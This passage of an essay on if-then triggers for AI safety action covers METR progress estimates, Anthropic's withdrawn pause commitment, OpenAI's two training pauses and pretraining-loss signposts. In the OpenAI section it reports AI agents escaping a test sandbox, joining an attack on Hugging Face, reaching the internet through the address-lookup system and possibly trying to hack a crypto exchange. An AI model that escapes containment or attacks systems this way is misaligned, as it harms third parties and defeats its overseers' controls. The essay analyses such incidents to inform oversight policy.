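If AI progresses twice as fast, the trigger has to be a quarter as high. An official who has just read that AI is improving faster than expected therefore needs to start sooner, even though they may want to wait until the situation is clearer.

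A trigger can easily go out of date when estimates of AI progress change, as METR's have. METR used to estimate that the length of software task AI can complete doubled about every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about its updated figures, put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months. The formula gives a trigger of 49 hours for the old estimate and 15 hours for the new one. If officials kept the old trigger while AI improved at the new speed, AI would reach the danger level six months after the trigger, with the controls half installed.

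Slow reporting has the same effect as slow building. If officials learn what a model can do two months after its developer does, they need 14 months of lead time instead of 12. With a doubling time of 4 months, the trigger falls from 20 hours to about 14.

The officials may also discover that they are already late. If AI can do 40-hour projects and that length doubles every 3 months, AI is two doublings, or six months, from the danger level. The officials would have to install the controls in half the time or get developers to slow down until each doubling took 6 months.

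An early trigger will sometimes lead to unnecessary work. If AI reaches 10 hours and then slows to a doubling every 6 months, the controls will be ready a year before anyone needs them. That may be acceptable for the power grid, but closing a whole industry a year early would be far more expensive.

Dividing the work into stages helps. Suppose that designing the controls takes six months and costs little, while installing them takes another six and costs a lot. With a doubling every 3 months, the officials should start the design at 10 hours but can wait until 40 hours to start the installation. If progress has slowed by then, they can recalculate the second trigger.

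All this assumes that someone can still measure what AI can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the abilities AI needs for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. If the longest project in a test takes 30 hours, the test can't distinguish an AI that can do 40-hour projects from one that can do 160-hour projects. A plan should therefore name a replacement measure in advance, or treat the loss of the measure as a warning sign.

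### Anthropic withdraws a promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic made one of the best-known if-then commitments when it said it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. In February 2026, it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Its main reason was that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on.

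Critics thought Anthropic was abandoning a promise as it became hard to keep. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision and objected that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first.

Anthropic's reason is serious, and it resembles Alexander's argument for keeping careful companies in the lead. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, so it could have foreseen the problem. If a company will stop only when its competitors do, it should say so from the start. For example, it could promise to pause for three months and to extend the pause only if two named rivals also pause. That promise is weaker, but other people can plan around it.

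Anthropic still publishes risk reports and has thresholds for dangerous abilities. The value of these reports and thresholds depends on whether outsiders can check the company's conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI that automates AI research in Anthropic's February report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used AI. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty people have judging how much AI helps them.

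The next report shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI has crossed a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements from that August. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of 2. Privately, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

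In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If the early warning is meant to give people time to prepare, even a small dispute over whether the threshold has been crossed can use up some of that time.

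Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its policy. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, which may have been vague or measured the wrong thing. But if the company makes the change as its models approach the threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a flaw or making an excuse. It should publish its models' results against both the old and new thresholds, and let someone else approve the change.

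### OpenAI pauses twice

OpenAI did stop twice. In July, thousands of its AI agents broke out of the closed environment where the company was testing them, and hundreds took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused training for two weeks from late July while it improved its security. It did not announce the pause until 18 August, so the public could not judge it while it was happening.

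The improvements did not last long. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that another agent got out on 20 September. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it could also use the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. It sent questions to a public chatbot through that system.

OpenAI had written a safety case, an argument with evidence that its training was safe enough to continue. The company, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), explained that the safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a gap in the network restrictions. OpenAI stopped the affected training run, and later stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with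 tools.

This is a useful kind of trigger because nobody had to agree on how intelligent the model was or when it would become dangerous. OpenAI had written down what had to be true for training to be safe, and part of it turned out to be false. The planners in Haasnoot and colleagues' work look for the same kind of condition when they ask what would make a dike fail.

OpenAI also said it would end the pause after confirming that it had closed the gap and then having people attack the system to look for other gaps. The pause ended on 1 October, according to the company's November post about managing frontier risk.

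However, OpenAI itself decided whether it had met those conditions. It had also restarted after the July incident with security measures that proved insufficient within weeks. Kahn reported that Transluce, an independent research firm, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that OpenAI had not responded to questions about it. An outside tester with the power to delay the restart would have made the second pause more convincing.

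The two companies' decisions are not a fair test of which one is more willing to stop. OpenAI's second pause lasted about eleven days and was meant to fix a particular fault after an embarrassing incident. Anthropic withdrew a promise that could have required it to stop for much longer while its rivals kept going. The pauses show that a leading company can stop its most advanced work for a short time, but not that one would stop for a year because of a test result.

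### Signposts that only companies can see

Anyone can measure sea level, but many of the best signposts for AI are data held inside a few companies. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published one of them, the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen.

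Pachocki proposed using the measure for a kind of if-then commitment, which Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI.

METR's analysts could then examine the trend for themselves. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used the figures for 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The logarithm of the models' perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself went from falling about 2% a year to about 14%.

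Other people offered less alarming explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. Ord worried that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. If OpenAI was catching up, the pace may soon fall back, and a government that set its trigger expecting the pace to last would act too early. If AI is speeding up the research, the government may have less time than the curve suggests.

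Loss would also have been a poor trigger on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. During that time, OpenAI made its models far more capable through later training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds at practice tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability.

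A limit on loss could encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly once allowed. Lorica attributes both concerns to Anthropic and suggests watching how much of the work of building new models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

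Planners who use several warning signs have to decide how many must appear before they act. Suppose that each of three measures has a 10% chance of giving a false alarm in a year, independently of the others. If one alarm triggers action, the chance of acting needlessly is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If two are required, it falls to about 3%, but the planners are more likely to miss a real danger. They could reasonably require one alarm for a minor step, such as extra testing, and two for a disruptive one, such as a pause.

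Companies have a reason to keep such figures private. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the losses would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Anthropic gave METR confidential data from August to October, including test scores for unreleased models, so that METR could assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

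METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and say where the missing evidence mattered. This is better than publishing nothing, but METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The same estimate was the main reason the AI Futures Project's November forecast gave earlier dates. As a result, much of the public evidence for a well-known forecast depends on data that the public can't see.

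The disagreement about the cause is hard to settle without the missing evidence. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's scores on a public index of AI capability began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have had the same one-time improvement a year later, rather than a new kind of acceleration caused by AI. METR, which had seen internal data, judged that AI probably accounted for most of the increase by October, but outsiders can't check how well those data rule out the simpler explanation.

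*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) notes that the companies that signed commitments in Seoul promised to be open except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. A figure that helps rivals build more powerful AI could fall under both exceptions, in which case companies would not have to publish it.

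A government could instead require companies to show everything to an independent body, which would publish only whether AI had reached the trigger and how confident the body was in that judgment. Competitors would learn little from this. But the body would need more power than METR had, because Anthropic could refuse METR's requests and METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

Openness by one company can also make it harder for the others to refuse. On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own losses, and Kaplan, its chief science officer, did so on 4 December. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed three other public measures: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators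 from several organisations regular access. Companies split up text differently and test on different data, so their losses are not directly comparable, but each company's trend can still serve as a signpost.

### Explaining a conditional plan to the public

If a plan depends on warning signs instead of a date, the planners won't look foolish when a particular year passes uneventfully. But the plan is harder to explain, because people need to know which signs the planners are watching, who decides whether they have appeared, what happens then, and what would cancel the action.

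A 2024 proposal for an international treaty would have required countries to stop some AI development when it came too close to escaping human control, but left AI safety institutes to set that threshold. In a comment on *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)*, one reader objected that the proposal advertised a solution while leaving its crucial details to others. The institutes may be the right bodies to choose a threshold, but until they do, the public can't know what it is being asked to support.

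For the invented power grid plan, with AI doubling every 4 months, a government could publish something like this:

> We will start fitting backup controls to the power grid if AI can complete software projects that take an expert 20 hours. We expect the grid to stay safe for about a year after that, which is how long the work takes. An independent office will test every leading AI model, publish the results within two weeks, and decide whether AI has reached the 20-hour level. Ministers cannot overrule its decision. The work will cost £300 million. We will stop it if the office finds, at a review after six months, that AI is likely to take at least three more years to reach 160 hours, the level at which we think it could attack the grid. We do not know when AI will reach 20 hours. If its rate of progress changes, the office will recalculate the trigger and publish its reasons.

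The statement explains that preparation starts at 20 hours, not that the grid becomes unsafe then. Without that explanation, people might panic when AI reached the trigger, or call it a false alarm if no blackout followed. The statement also gives the cost and the conditions for stopping, so that people who doubt the danger can see they are not agreeing to permanent spending.

People will distrust the last paragraph, since a government could use it to move the trigger whenever the work became inconvenient. One safeguard is to publish the formula in advance. If the office then finds that the doubling time has fallen from 4 months to 3, anyone can work out that the trigger should fall from 20 hours to 10, and a minister who wants to raise it to 40 would have to argue that progress has slowed.

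The government should test the statement on readers before publishing it. It could ask them what will happen when AI reaches 20 hours, who decides, and what would stop the work. If many say the government expects a blackout within a year, the first paragraph needs rewriting.
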